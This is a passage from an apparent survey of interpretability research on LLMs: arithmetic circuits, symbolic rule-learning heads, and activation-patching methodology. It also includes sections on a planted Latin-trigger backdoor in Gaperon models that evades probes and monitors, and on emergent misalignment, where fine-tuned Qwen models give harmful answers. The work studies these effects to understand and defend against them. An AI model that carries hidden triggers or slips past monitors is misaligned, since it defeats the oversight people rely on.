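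The ablation experiments are a better test. When the researchers set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero, accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on prompts that did not fit it. Other heuristics may still support the answer, which would explain the remaining accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers ablated neurons from all the heuristics that applied to each prompt. This reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The same held at earlier stages of training, so the heuristics had not replaced an older mechanism since the first stage with good arithmetic performance.

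The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected fewer heuristics to apply to prompts the model got wrong, but on average more did. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was only slightly lower on these prompts.

From these results, they concluded that the models neither memorize every sum nor run a robust algorithm, but combine many memorized rules.

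### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied Llama3.1-8B and two of the four models that Nikankin's group had tested, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and reached a different conclusion. They used only sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and first examined how the models represent a single number.

They found that the hidden state at a number a is well approximated by one component that grows steadily with a and several that repeat. For a repeating component with period T, the pair

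cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

gives a position on a circle that completes one turn each time a increases by T. The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the number 17 lies seven tenths of the way around, at the same position as 7 or 27. The circle with period 2 separates even from odd numbers. A steady rise combined with a circle forms a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalized helix. It has nine components, one linear and two for each of the four circles.

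A good fit could still describe something the model doesn't use. To test this, they patched the fitted state, instead of the actual one, from a clean problem into one with a different first operand, and measured how much the logit of the clean problem's answer rose. As alternatives, they tried a nine-term polynomial and the nine directions along which the states varied most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). The table shows the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

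| Problem | Actual state | Helix | Nine PCA directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

The helix preserved most of the effect and beat the alternatives for addition and subtraction. It did worse than PCA for division and multiplication, so the models probably also use some other structure for those operations.

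On a circle, addition becomes rotation. On the circle with period 10, 17 is at 0.7 of a turn, and adding 25 rotates it by another 0.5. The total is 1.2 turns, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 42. On the circle with period 100, the sum is 0.17 + 0.25 = 0.42 of a turn, which is the position of 42. Researchers had earlier found this method in small transformers trained on modular addition and named it the Clock algorithm.

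Kantamneni and Tegmark describe three stages of addition in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the representations of a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a representation of a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert it into the logits of the answer. Path patching and fits to the MLP outputs support the last two stages. From layer 14 to 18, the helix for a + b fits the MLP outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect passes through later components. From layer 19 on, the fit is worse, and more of the effect reaches the logits directly.

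This division helps explain the shift in Stolfo's same-result control, which also used GPT-J. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 read the operands, so they should still have some effect when 14 + 18 replaces 25 + 7, as long as their outputs encode more than the sum. By layers 19 and 20, little would remain except the sum, 32, which is the same for both prompts.

The missing piece is the rotation itself. The natural way to compute it is a trigonometric identity such as

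cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the model. They show which quantities go into the middle MLPs and which come out, not how the MLPs multiply them.

### Rules or an algorithm

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives a third description, using Anthropic's attribution graphs of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph maps how learned features influence one another and the output on one prompt. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), summarize the proposed mechanism as two pathways, one for coarse and one for fine-grained numerical processing. For example, if a coarse estimate puts 36 + 59 between 90 and 99, and a separate calculation from 6 and 9 shows that the sum ends in 5, only 95 satisfies both.

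The three accounts have a lot in common at the level of single components. Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined individual neurons in GPT-J, and found that 1% of them were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. Waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 described the input to each neuron well. If a neuron's input peaks whenever a + b ends in 3, Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as a wave with period 10, and Nikankin's group would call it a digit-pattern neuron. A wave with period 100 is high over a broad interval, much like a range neuron. Nikankin's group plotted activations after the neuron's nonlinear function, which suppresses low values and can make a smooth wave look like a rule that either applies or doesn't. The coarse and fine pathways in Claude are also consistent with the wave description, with long periods or the linear component giving the approximate size and short periods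 giving the last digit.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons that fit both descriptions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents months on a circle with period 12, but it doesn't add on that circle. It treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 using periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP, took part in this addition across all the tasks. They formed a separate cluster for each period, and each cluster computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 for period 2 and 4 for periods 5 and 10.

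Researchers still disagree about how the computation is organized. Nikankin describes many independent rules that push the logits toward the answer, in no particular order. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the model first forms a representation of the sum, which later layers then use. Their patching results in GPT-J support this claim. Replacing the hidden state at the last token with a nine-component fit to a + b worked better at some layers than using 27 PCA directions. But the fit mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, and they suggest that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods the model uses at once.

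For Llama, the best evidence that the model represents the sum comes from changing that representation directly. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire summarizes its study of months. The researchers moved the sum along all its circles while the model answered a question about months, and the predicted month changed accordingly. They had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to get this effect, so the experiment shows that later layers can use this representation but is weaker evidence of how much they normally depend on it.

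Accuracy alone can't show whether the process is an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues use the models' errors to distinguish the process from a genuine algorithm, but a correct procedure also makes errors if it works on imprecise representations. The studies also disagree about which components perform which step. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) attributes the approximate size of the answer mainly to MLPs and the remainders mainly to attention layers. That paper analyzed a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on addition, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs did most of the computation in GPT-J.

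The two accounts are largely compatible for addition. Nikankin's group describes the individual neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe what those neurons compute together. There is no comparable description of the whole calculation for multiplication and division, where the helix explains less and Nikankin's group needed more heads or special categories.

### Symbols, word problems and code

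If the model generally uses the heuristic neurons to do arithmetic, they should also matter when a problem is written in a different format. Naganna and colleagues tested this with bare expressions, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied widely by format, with Llama-3-8B correctly answering 96.9% of 2,520 multiplication problems as code, 75.4% as expressions and 65.3% as word problems.

They studied this model, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each format and operation, they used attribution patching to select 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, and then actual patching to find the best 200. In Llama-3-8B, they restricted the search to the upper half of the network and to the last token.

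The three lists for addition in Llama-3-8B had 784 neurons in common. If these come from the lists of 200 neurons per layer, the three lists share about a quarter of their neurons, whereas random lists would share less than one neuron in total on average. The overlap was proportionally greatest among the 50 to 100 strongest neurons in each layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

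Naganna and colleagues then kept only the shared neurons in the upper MLPs and set the others to their averages. For addition and subtraction, starting from lists of 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough to bring faithfulness close to the full model's. Multiplication and division needed larger lists. When they instead ablated the shared neurons, faithfulness fell quickly, while ablating equally many random ones had little effect. These tests left all the attention heads and lower layers intact, so the results concern only the last part of the calculation.

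The researchers also looked for problems that the model solved in one format but not another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With lists of 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. For multiplication, it corrected 80% to 85%, and copying random neurons corrected almost none. They concluded that the failures come from different activations in a common circuit, not different circuits.

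The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. Many of the copied neurons directly promote the answer, and in the successful run they promote the right one, so copying them can insert the answer into the failed run. Any denoising experiment late in a network has this limitation. The high success rate does show that the later layers can use these activations in either format. It does not show that the earlier steps are the same, and some evidence suggests they are not. Naganna and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, in which a small set of attention connections brought operands to the last token for simple arithmetic but failed on word problems and code.

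The shared neurons also keep their roles only in part. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of them matched exactly the same kinds of heuristic in all three formats, compared with 5.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For multiplication, 20.1% did, compared with 2.4% after shuffling. A neuron can match several kinds of heuristic, so those without an exact match often still had some kinds in common between two formats. For multiplication, the average overlap between formats was 0.76, where 1 means identical sets, but shuffled labels gave 0.57 because some kinds of heuristic are so common.

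These results extend the heuristic account beyond bare expressions, but only in Llama models that store each number up to 999 as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B reads numbers digit by digit, so it must use additional steps to combine them. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) studied addition in the smaller Gemma-2-2b, covering every combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits. They patched attention heads for each combination and compared the maps of important heads. The maps fell into three groups, one for operands of equal length, one for pairs with a single-digit operand, and one for all other pairs.

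Sun and colleagues interpret the groups as different algorithms. Different heads could also do the same job for numbers of different lengths, since the digits to combine are different distances apart. The researchers did not patch the MLPs, where the studies of GPT-J and Llama found most of the calculation, so they could have missed a common mechanism for adding digits.

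## Later tasks: abstract rules, hidden triggers and harmful fine-tuning

A model relies on what it learned in training to add two numbers, but it can also pick up a new rule from a few examples in the prompt. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used mediation analysis to study how Llama3-70B picks up such rules.

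The prompts contain two complete examples of three tokens each, followed by a third example without its last token. Under the rule ABA, the last token of an example repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The researchers chose the tokens at random, so the model could not rely on which words usually occur together. The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

### Separating the rule from the answer

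Patching between ordinary ABA and ABB prompts could change the answer in two ways. The patched head might carry the rule, or it might carry the answer itself. To separate these, Yang and colleagues used pairs like this one, shortened here to one example and a query:

| Example | Query | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| pen lid pen | cup hat | ABA | cup |
| lid pen pen | hat cup | ABB | cup |

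Both prompts have the same answer, so a head that only carries "cup" has no effect when patched from the second prompt into the first. A head that carries the rule ABB should make the model repeat the second token of the first query, "hat". That answer is wrong for both original prompts, so a patch can't produce it by copying the other prompt's answer. Stolfo's group had earlier paired sums with the same result for a similar reason. To find heads that carry tokens, Yang's group kept the rule and swapped the two tokens of the query.

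A head's score is the change it causes in the logit difference between the expected new answer and the original one. If "hat" scores 4 below "cup" before the patch and 1 below it afterward, the head's score is 3. The highest scores belonged to three groups of heads:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the last token of each example. They attend to the earlier copy of that token and pass on whether it stood first or second.
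- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last tokens of the examples and predict which role, A or B, comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, attend to the query token with that role and copy it to the output.

Ablating the top-scoring heads of any one group quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. The researchers had to ablate almost all of the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers to get the same effect. The scores come from only 20 prompts, although the ablations used 20 different ones.

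Yang and colleagues interpret the circuit as a form of symbol processing. But the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads contained some information about the literal tokens, so the symbols are not fully abstract. With only two rules, each symbol only distinguishes whether the repeated token came first or second.

### From one example to ten

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) examines whether additional examples add new heads to this circuit or strengthen the ones already in it. Wessel studied Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, which make many mistakes when given few examples. On ABA prompts, Gemma's accuracy rose from 17% with one example to 99% with ten.

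Wessel scored every head on 200 prompt pairs for each type of comparison. Gemma has 208 heads, so a few could have high average scores by luck. If a head has no effect, its score on a pair is as likely to be positive as negative. Wessel therefore reversed the signs of the pairs' scores at random 5,000 times and recorded the highest average of any head each time. A head counted as significant if its real average exceeded 95% of these maxima. With ten examples, Gemma had seven significant symbolic induction heads and nine significant retrieval heads.

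The leading heads stayed mostly the same as Wessel added examples. Four of Gemma's five strongest symbolic induction heads were the same with one, two, four and ten examples. On ABB prompts, the strongest head's score rose from 0.9 to 7.4. In Qwen, however, the strongest symbolic induction head's score rose from 2.20 with one example to 3.51 with two, then fell to 1.67 with ten, perhaps because other heads began to perform part of the same computation.

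These scores include only pairs that Gemma answered correctly. They show that the circuit is active when Gemma succeeds after one example, but not what happens on the 83% of ABA prompts where Gemma fails.

Patching between prompts of different lengths gives better evidence. The target prompt has one example, and the donor prompt has ten, the last of which is the target's example. The table shows percentage accuracy on ABA prompts after Wessel replaced the outputs of selected heads in the target with those from the donor.

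| Heads patched | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 59.5 | 27.0 |
| All three groups | 87.5 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Retrieval only | 67.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| Symbolic induction only | 70.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Symbolic induction, shuffled tokens | 54.0 | 83.0 | 56.0 |
| Random heads | 9.0 | 66.5 | 30.0 |

The last two rows are controls. The donor and target usually end with the same query, so a patch might just insert the correct answer. One control therefore uses a donor with shuffled tokens, which follows the same rule but shares no tokens with the target. The donor's answer would be wrong for the target, so any improvement must come from information about the rule. The other control patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit, to test whether activations from a longer prompt help regardless of which heads they come from. Patching random heads made Gemma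 worse and helped the other two models only slightly.

In Llama, shuffled donors worked as well as matching ones. In Gemma and Qwen, they produced 69% and 52% of the improvement, so the symbolic induction heads in those two models seem to carry both the rule and some information about specific tokens.

Wessel did not report a shuffled-token experiment with all three groups, so part of Gemma's rise to 87.5% may come from inserting the answer. Wessel argues that pure insertion would have raised accuracy to 99%, the level Gemma reaches with ten examples. But an incomplete set of heads could insert the answer and still fall short of 99%. The 54% result with shuffled tokens is stronger evidence that the heads carry the rule.

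Wessel also patched activations into prompts with no examples, which consist of two tokens and have no correct answer. With activations from an ABA donor, Gemma repeated the first token in 56% of cases, compared with 1% without the patch. With activations from an ABB donor, it repeated the second token in 73% of cases, compared with 8% without the patch.

Wessel concludes that the circuit is already in the weights before the model is given any examples. In one sense this is trivial, because a prompt never changes the weights. The informative result is that the later parts of the model can apply a rule that isn't in the prompt, once they receive a signal for it.

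### Replacing the examples with a vector

Yang's group found that the symbolic induction heads overlap little with ordinary induction heads (a correlation of 0.13) but heavily with the heads that produce function vectors (0.82). A function vector is the sum of selected heads' average outputs over many prompts for one task. Adding it to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

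Wessel built such vectors from 29 heads in Gemma and added them at layer 12. This raised accuracy on ABA prompts without examples from 1% to 86%, while a random vector of the same length gave 0%. Setting the retrieval heads to zero cut accuracy with the function vector to 13%. Doing the same to the symbolic induction heads cut it only to 65%, and made no difference on ABB prompts. The function vector can therefore replace much of what the symbolic induction heads do, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a token.

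To get these results, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25, which raises the same doubt as the enlarged circles in Goodfire's study of months. At its original size, the vector increased accuracy to only 2%.

Models can also learn these rules without the full circuit. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on the same kind of task, using GPT-2 small's settings. Mediation analysis again found symbol abstraction heads, but instead of using symbolic induction and retrieval heads, these models appeared to rotate the representations of the query tokens so that the output layer could read the correct one.

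Li and Webb then swapped the average representations of roles A and B at the last token of the example and counted how often the model's answer changed to the one given by the other rule. The answer changed in 98% of cases for models trained on data where any token could play either role, but in almost none for models trained on data where each token always had the same role. Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on prompts like those they had trained on, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has learned an abstract rule.

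### A Latin phrase that switches the output to French

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a harmless backdoor in the 32-layer model Gaperon-8B. The model's developers had planted a three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens) in the training data. After this phrase, the model continues English text in French.

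The clean prompts were 100 English passages followed by the trigger. In the corrupted prompts, random noise replaced the trigger's embeddings. As a control, the researchers also put the nine tokens in random order. No single French word is the correct continuation, so they compared two sets of words:

LD = average logit of the French tokens − average logit of the English tokens

They expressed the effect of each patch as a share of the total effect, which they call the recovery.

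The results suggest three stages, broadly like those that Geva's group had proposed for factual recall.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the trigger at its last token. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the recovery, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. With the tokens in random order, the effects of all 128 heads tested were close to zero. The order of whole words mattered much less. Five of the six possible orders triggered French at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, did so 70% of the time. The heads may therefore assemble each word from its tokens and then detect that all three words are present.

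In the middle layers, the signal remains at the last token, but probes trained to distinguish French from English mostly classify the state there as English. Replacing that state with its corrupted version still removes the preference for French, so probes can also miss information that the model uses. A monitor that looked for signs of ordinary French in these layers would not detect the trigger.

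Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the direction representing natural French, but they acknowledge that after layer 5 this direction varies too much between sentences to provide a stable axis. The probe results support the weaker claim that a probe doesn't identify the signal as ordinary French.

The last layer's MLP converts the signal into higher scores for French words. Restoring its output alone recovered 62% of the effect. The next-largest contribution, 22%, came from attention in layer 17. This contribution varied widely between prompts, and follow-up experiments did not establish what the layer does.

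Corrupting the state at the last token removed the effect at every layer, including those before the heads had gathered the trigger there. This is probably because that position holds part of the trigger, and the model needs all the parts. Noising gave the same kind of result in the "Nobel Peace" example.

The starting point of the first stage is less certain. Restoring the state at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the researchers replaced the trigger with noise, but 47% when they replaced it with common English words. The results for layer 7 and above barely changed.

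### The trigger and ordinary language

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether such triggers use the same heads as ordinary French and German. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their corrupted prompts contained invented Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger. This is a stricter contrast than noise, because both prompts contain an odd Latin phrase.

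They patched each head's average output on prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one, and measured the log probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. To find the heads for ordinary language, they did the same with French or German passages in place of the trigger and English passages as the corrupted prompts. They compared the top ten heads from each list using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Random lists would average less than 0.01.

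Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components. The unusual signal in the middle layers is compatible with this, because it could still end up in components that handle ordinary French. However, ablation did not confirm the role of the shared heads for French in the two larger models. Removing them had no significant effect on how well the models predicted French text, compared with removing random heads. The effect was clear for German. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because they saw so much of it in training.

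### Measuring a behavior longer than one token

The language switch is visible in the next token, but whether an answer is harmful or sycophantic depends on the whole response. Researchers could patch each component, let the model write a response and have a person or another model judge it. Testing 208 heads on 50 prompts this way would require more than 10,000 judgments. In *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues point out that such judgments are expensive and measure an intervention's effect only coarsely.

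*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) describes a method that uses existing pairs of long responses that differ in one respect, such as verse and prose. The method measures how strongly each component mediates the contrast and selects the strongest mediators for steering, which means changing activations to control the model's behavior. The paper tests the method on refusal, sycophancy and writing style in three models.

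One way to score a fixed response y to a prompt x is its average log probability per token:

q(y) = (1/n) × Σ log p(token t | x, earlier tokens of y)

where n is the number of tokens in the response. The difference between the scores of a harmful and a harmless response then plays the role of the logit difference. If the scores are −1.2 and −1.5, the difference is 0.3. This measure requires no generation or judge, but a model may assign a high probability to a response that it would rarely write itself.

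Researchers can also measure how far a patch moves the model's hidden state in a direction associated with the behavior. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* (Qin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study how models play characters. It found that a model first gathers clues about the requested character, then combines them into a stable intention and turns that intention into words.

### Tracing harmful fine-tuning

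Models fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field can also give harmful answers on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads involved. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations for extreme sports. On 168 prompts from other fields, the models gave misaligned responses 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively.

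The cause in this study is the fine-tuning, so the two runs differ in the model instead of the prompt. In Pearl's notation, x₀ is the original model and x₁ is the fine-tuned one. Patching between them is possible because they have the same architecture. Haseeb and Tahir traced the heads in three steps:

1. They took 50 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned response. They averaged the fine-tuned model's hidden states over the tokens of each response and subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one. The mean of these differences, scaled to a length of 1, is the misalignment direction v.
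2. They ran the original model on the prompts alone, replacing one head's output with that of the fine-tuned model.
3. They measured how far this turned the hidden state h toward v at the last token of the prompt in layer 23:

restoration = cos(h patched, v) − cos(h original, v)

They chose layer 23 because the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models differed strongly and consistently along the direction v there. This direction may also capture differences in style or content between the responses. But pushing the hidden state along it raised the number of the sports model's misaligned responses from 30 to 48 out of 80.

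Heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18 ranked in the top five in all three models. If each top five were drawn at random from the 368 heads tested, the chance of even one head appearing in all three lists would be less than one in a thousand.

The three lists are not independent, though, because the models started from the same weights and the researchers traced them with the same prompts and response pairs, all of which the medical model had written. Every selected head was also in layers 17 to 22, just below the layer where the researchers measured the effect. Haseeb and Tahir also fine-tuned a model on harmless medical advice. Ranking its heads the same way would show how much of the overlap is specific to harmful training.

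The five selected heads account for only part of the shift toward the direction. Patching all five into the original model at once produced about 22% of the full shift for the medical model, 48% for the financial model and 52% for the sports model.

### What nine test prompts can support

Haseeb and Tahir then tested whether the heads affect what the models write. While each fine-tuned model generated a response, they replaced the outputs of its five selected heads with those the original model would produce for the same text. As controls, they used ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. A DeepSeek model judged the responses, and only coherent ones could count as misaligned. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses for nine prompts with 16 responses each.

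| Heads replaced | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Five selected heads | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Random heads, average of ten sets | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |
| Difference between selected and random | −10.6 | −42.8 | −31.5 |
| 95% interval for this difference | −20.2 to −1.7 | −53.9 to −31.9 | −44.7 to −19.7 |

The number of coherent responses did not fall, so the selected heads did not reduce misalignment by making the models incoherent.

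Each condition has 144 responses, but responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the test provides much less information than 144 independent responses would. Haseeb and Tahir accounted for this by resampling whole prompts when they computed the intervals, but with only nine prompts, such intervals still tend to be too narrow.

For the financial and sports models, the differences are large enough that this hardly matters. The medical result is much weaker, since a slightly wider interval would include zero. The selected heads reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets, but a set with no special role would do so about one time in eleven.

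The experiment supports a causal role for the selected heads in at least two of the models, but it doesn't measure how much the intervention would reduce misalignment in general. The nine prompts come from a collection that the researchers built from pairs of aligned and misaligned responses by the medical model, and all three models gave misaligned answers more often on these nine than on the 168 broader prompts.

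### Exchanging heads between models

Finding the same heads in several models doesn't show that they do the same thing in each. Haseeb and Tahir therefore replaced the outputs of the three shared heads in one fine-tuned model, the target, with those from another, the donor. They measured the preference S for the misaligned response over the aligned one, using the average log probabilities, and computed

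recovery = (S with donor heads − S with original heads) / (S of the target − S with original heads)

where the "original heads" are those of the model before fine-tuning. A value of 1 means that the donor's heads have the same effect on the preference as the target's own, and 0 means that they have no more effect than the original ones. The table shows the averages over the same nine prompts, or eight for the financial target, where the effect on one prompt was too small to divide by.

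| Donor | Medical target | Financial target | Sports target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Financial | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The heads of the financial and sports models had nearly the same average effect when swapped, while those of the medical model were weaker substitutes. Results for single prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73, so prompts could differ considerably even when the average was near 1.

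The direction of the effect was more consistent, because in every case the donor's heads changed the preference in the same direction as the target's own heads did. This held even for a prompt on which the heads made the misaligned response less likely, so the heads don't simply add a fixed amount of misalignment to every answer.

Heads with similar effects may still perform different computations. A head's output depends on the layers below it, which fine-tuning also changed, so an exchange can transfer the effects of changes in those layers. Haseeb and Tahir measured the transfer only on fixed responses, so they didn't test whether a model with another model's heads would write harmful answers as often as before.

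## How corruption, metric and unit of patching change the result

The studies described so far differ in how they corrupted prompts, which metric they used to measure the output, and how much they patched, from one neuron to ten layers. When two studies locate a behavior in different places, any of these choices may be the reason. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) varied the choices separately to see how much the results changed.

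### Noise or a matched word

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. The first adds Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings, as Meng's group had done. The second replaces the key word with a similar one that has the same number of tokens, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in".

The factual recall experiment used 145 pairs of prompts with different subjects and restored MLP activations in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, five layers at a time. When the subject was corrupted with noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with the original tracing results. When the subject was swapped for another, the peak barely stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

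One possible reason is that the two corruptions remove different information. After the swap, the prompt still names a landmark, so a restored state only has to change which landmark it is. Noise may also hide that the subject is a landmark, which leaves more for the restored state to bring back. But noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, the effects were up to four times more concentrated when Zhang and Nanda swapped the operands than with noise, and for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same result.

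In one experiment on indirect object identification, researchers corrupted the second "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary". They then restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
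|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swapped name | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

All of these heads belong to the circuit that Wang's group found, but no row contains more than one of the three main name movers. Head 0.10 in the last row also has the wrong sign. It normally helps by attending from the second "John" to the first. Zhang and Nanda found that this attention largely disappears under noise, perhaps because the head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly.

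Noisy embeddings match no real token, so the layers receive inputs unlike any in the training data. The attention of the name movers is some evidence that this disrupts the model. On clean prompts, they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". After the name swap, the pattern was the same with the two names reversed, but after noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had therefore damaged more than the information about which name is repeated, and it made the S-inhibition heads look less important. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

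They recommend swapping words whenever possible. Noise remains an option when no similar word exists or the alternatives have a different number of tokens, but the result then also depends on the strength of the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than in the original tracing experiments, the model can still give the correct answer, so patching has nothing to restore.

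The result also depends on which words are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda left the second "John" alone and replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names, they detected all three name movers and both negative name movers using the logit difference, but none of the S-inhibition heads. This corruption traces the names themselves, whereas changing the second "John" traces which name is repeated, and neither finds the whole circuit.

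### Probability, ratios and logits

Suppose that a correct and a wrong token share all of the probability. If d is the logit difference between them, the probability of the correct token is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The same change in d then has very different effects on p:

| p before | p after adding 2 to d | p after subtracting 2 from d |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 88.1% | 11.9% |
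| 99% | 99.9% | 93.1% |

Adding 2 to the logit difference d raises the probability of "Mary" by 38 percentage points from a start of 50%, but by less than one point from 99%. A component's effect on probability thus depends on the probability the model already gave "Mary". Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component that always adds the same amount in favor of "Mary" changes d by roughly the same amount each time. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore consider logits the more natural unit.

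Probability ratios give very unequal scores to two components that change the logit difference d between two tokens by the same amount in opposite directions. The ratio of the tokens' probabilities equals e^d, so adding 2 to d multiplies the ratio by 7.4. Vig's study of gender bias measures the change relative to the baseline ratio, which makes this an effect of +6.4. Subtracting 2 from d gives an effect of only −0.86.

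Using Stolfo's measure for arithmetic, Zhang and Nanda found an extremely sharp peak for swapped operands, mostly because the measure divides by the imported result's tiny probability before the patch. On a single prompt, this divisor is the same for every layer, so it makes that part of the curve taller without moving the peak. But when the measure is averaged over prompts, the divisor gives the most weight to prompts where the imported result was least likely.

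Probability can also hide components that lower the correct answer. If corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 1%, no patch can lower it by more than one percentage point. This is why head 11.10 is missing from the second row of the table of heads. After the name swap, "Mary" had an average probability of 3%, and restoring the head lowered this by 2.2 percentage points, just short of the threshold for detection. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.05%. Measuring probability then failed to detect either negative name mover, while the logit difference still detected both.

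In factual recall, the measure affected which tokens seemed important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of the MLPs over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the corruption is noise and the metric is the logit difference, the last subject token no longer has the larger total over all layers. This weakens the claim that the token is special, although the total doesn't show whether the middle-layer peak is still there.

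The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when the wrong answer becomes less likely. Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that breaks the model, leaving both answers equally likely, moves the difference to 0 and appears to restore half of the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two logits separately and comparing several measures. They advise against using accuracy for a first search, because it attributes the whole effect to whichever component pushes the answer over the threshold.

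### Restoring several layers at once

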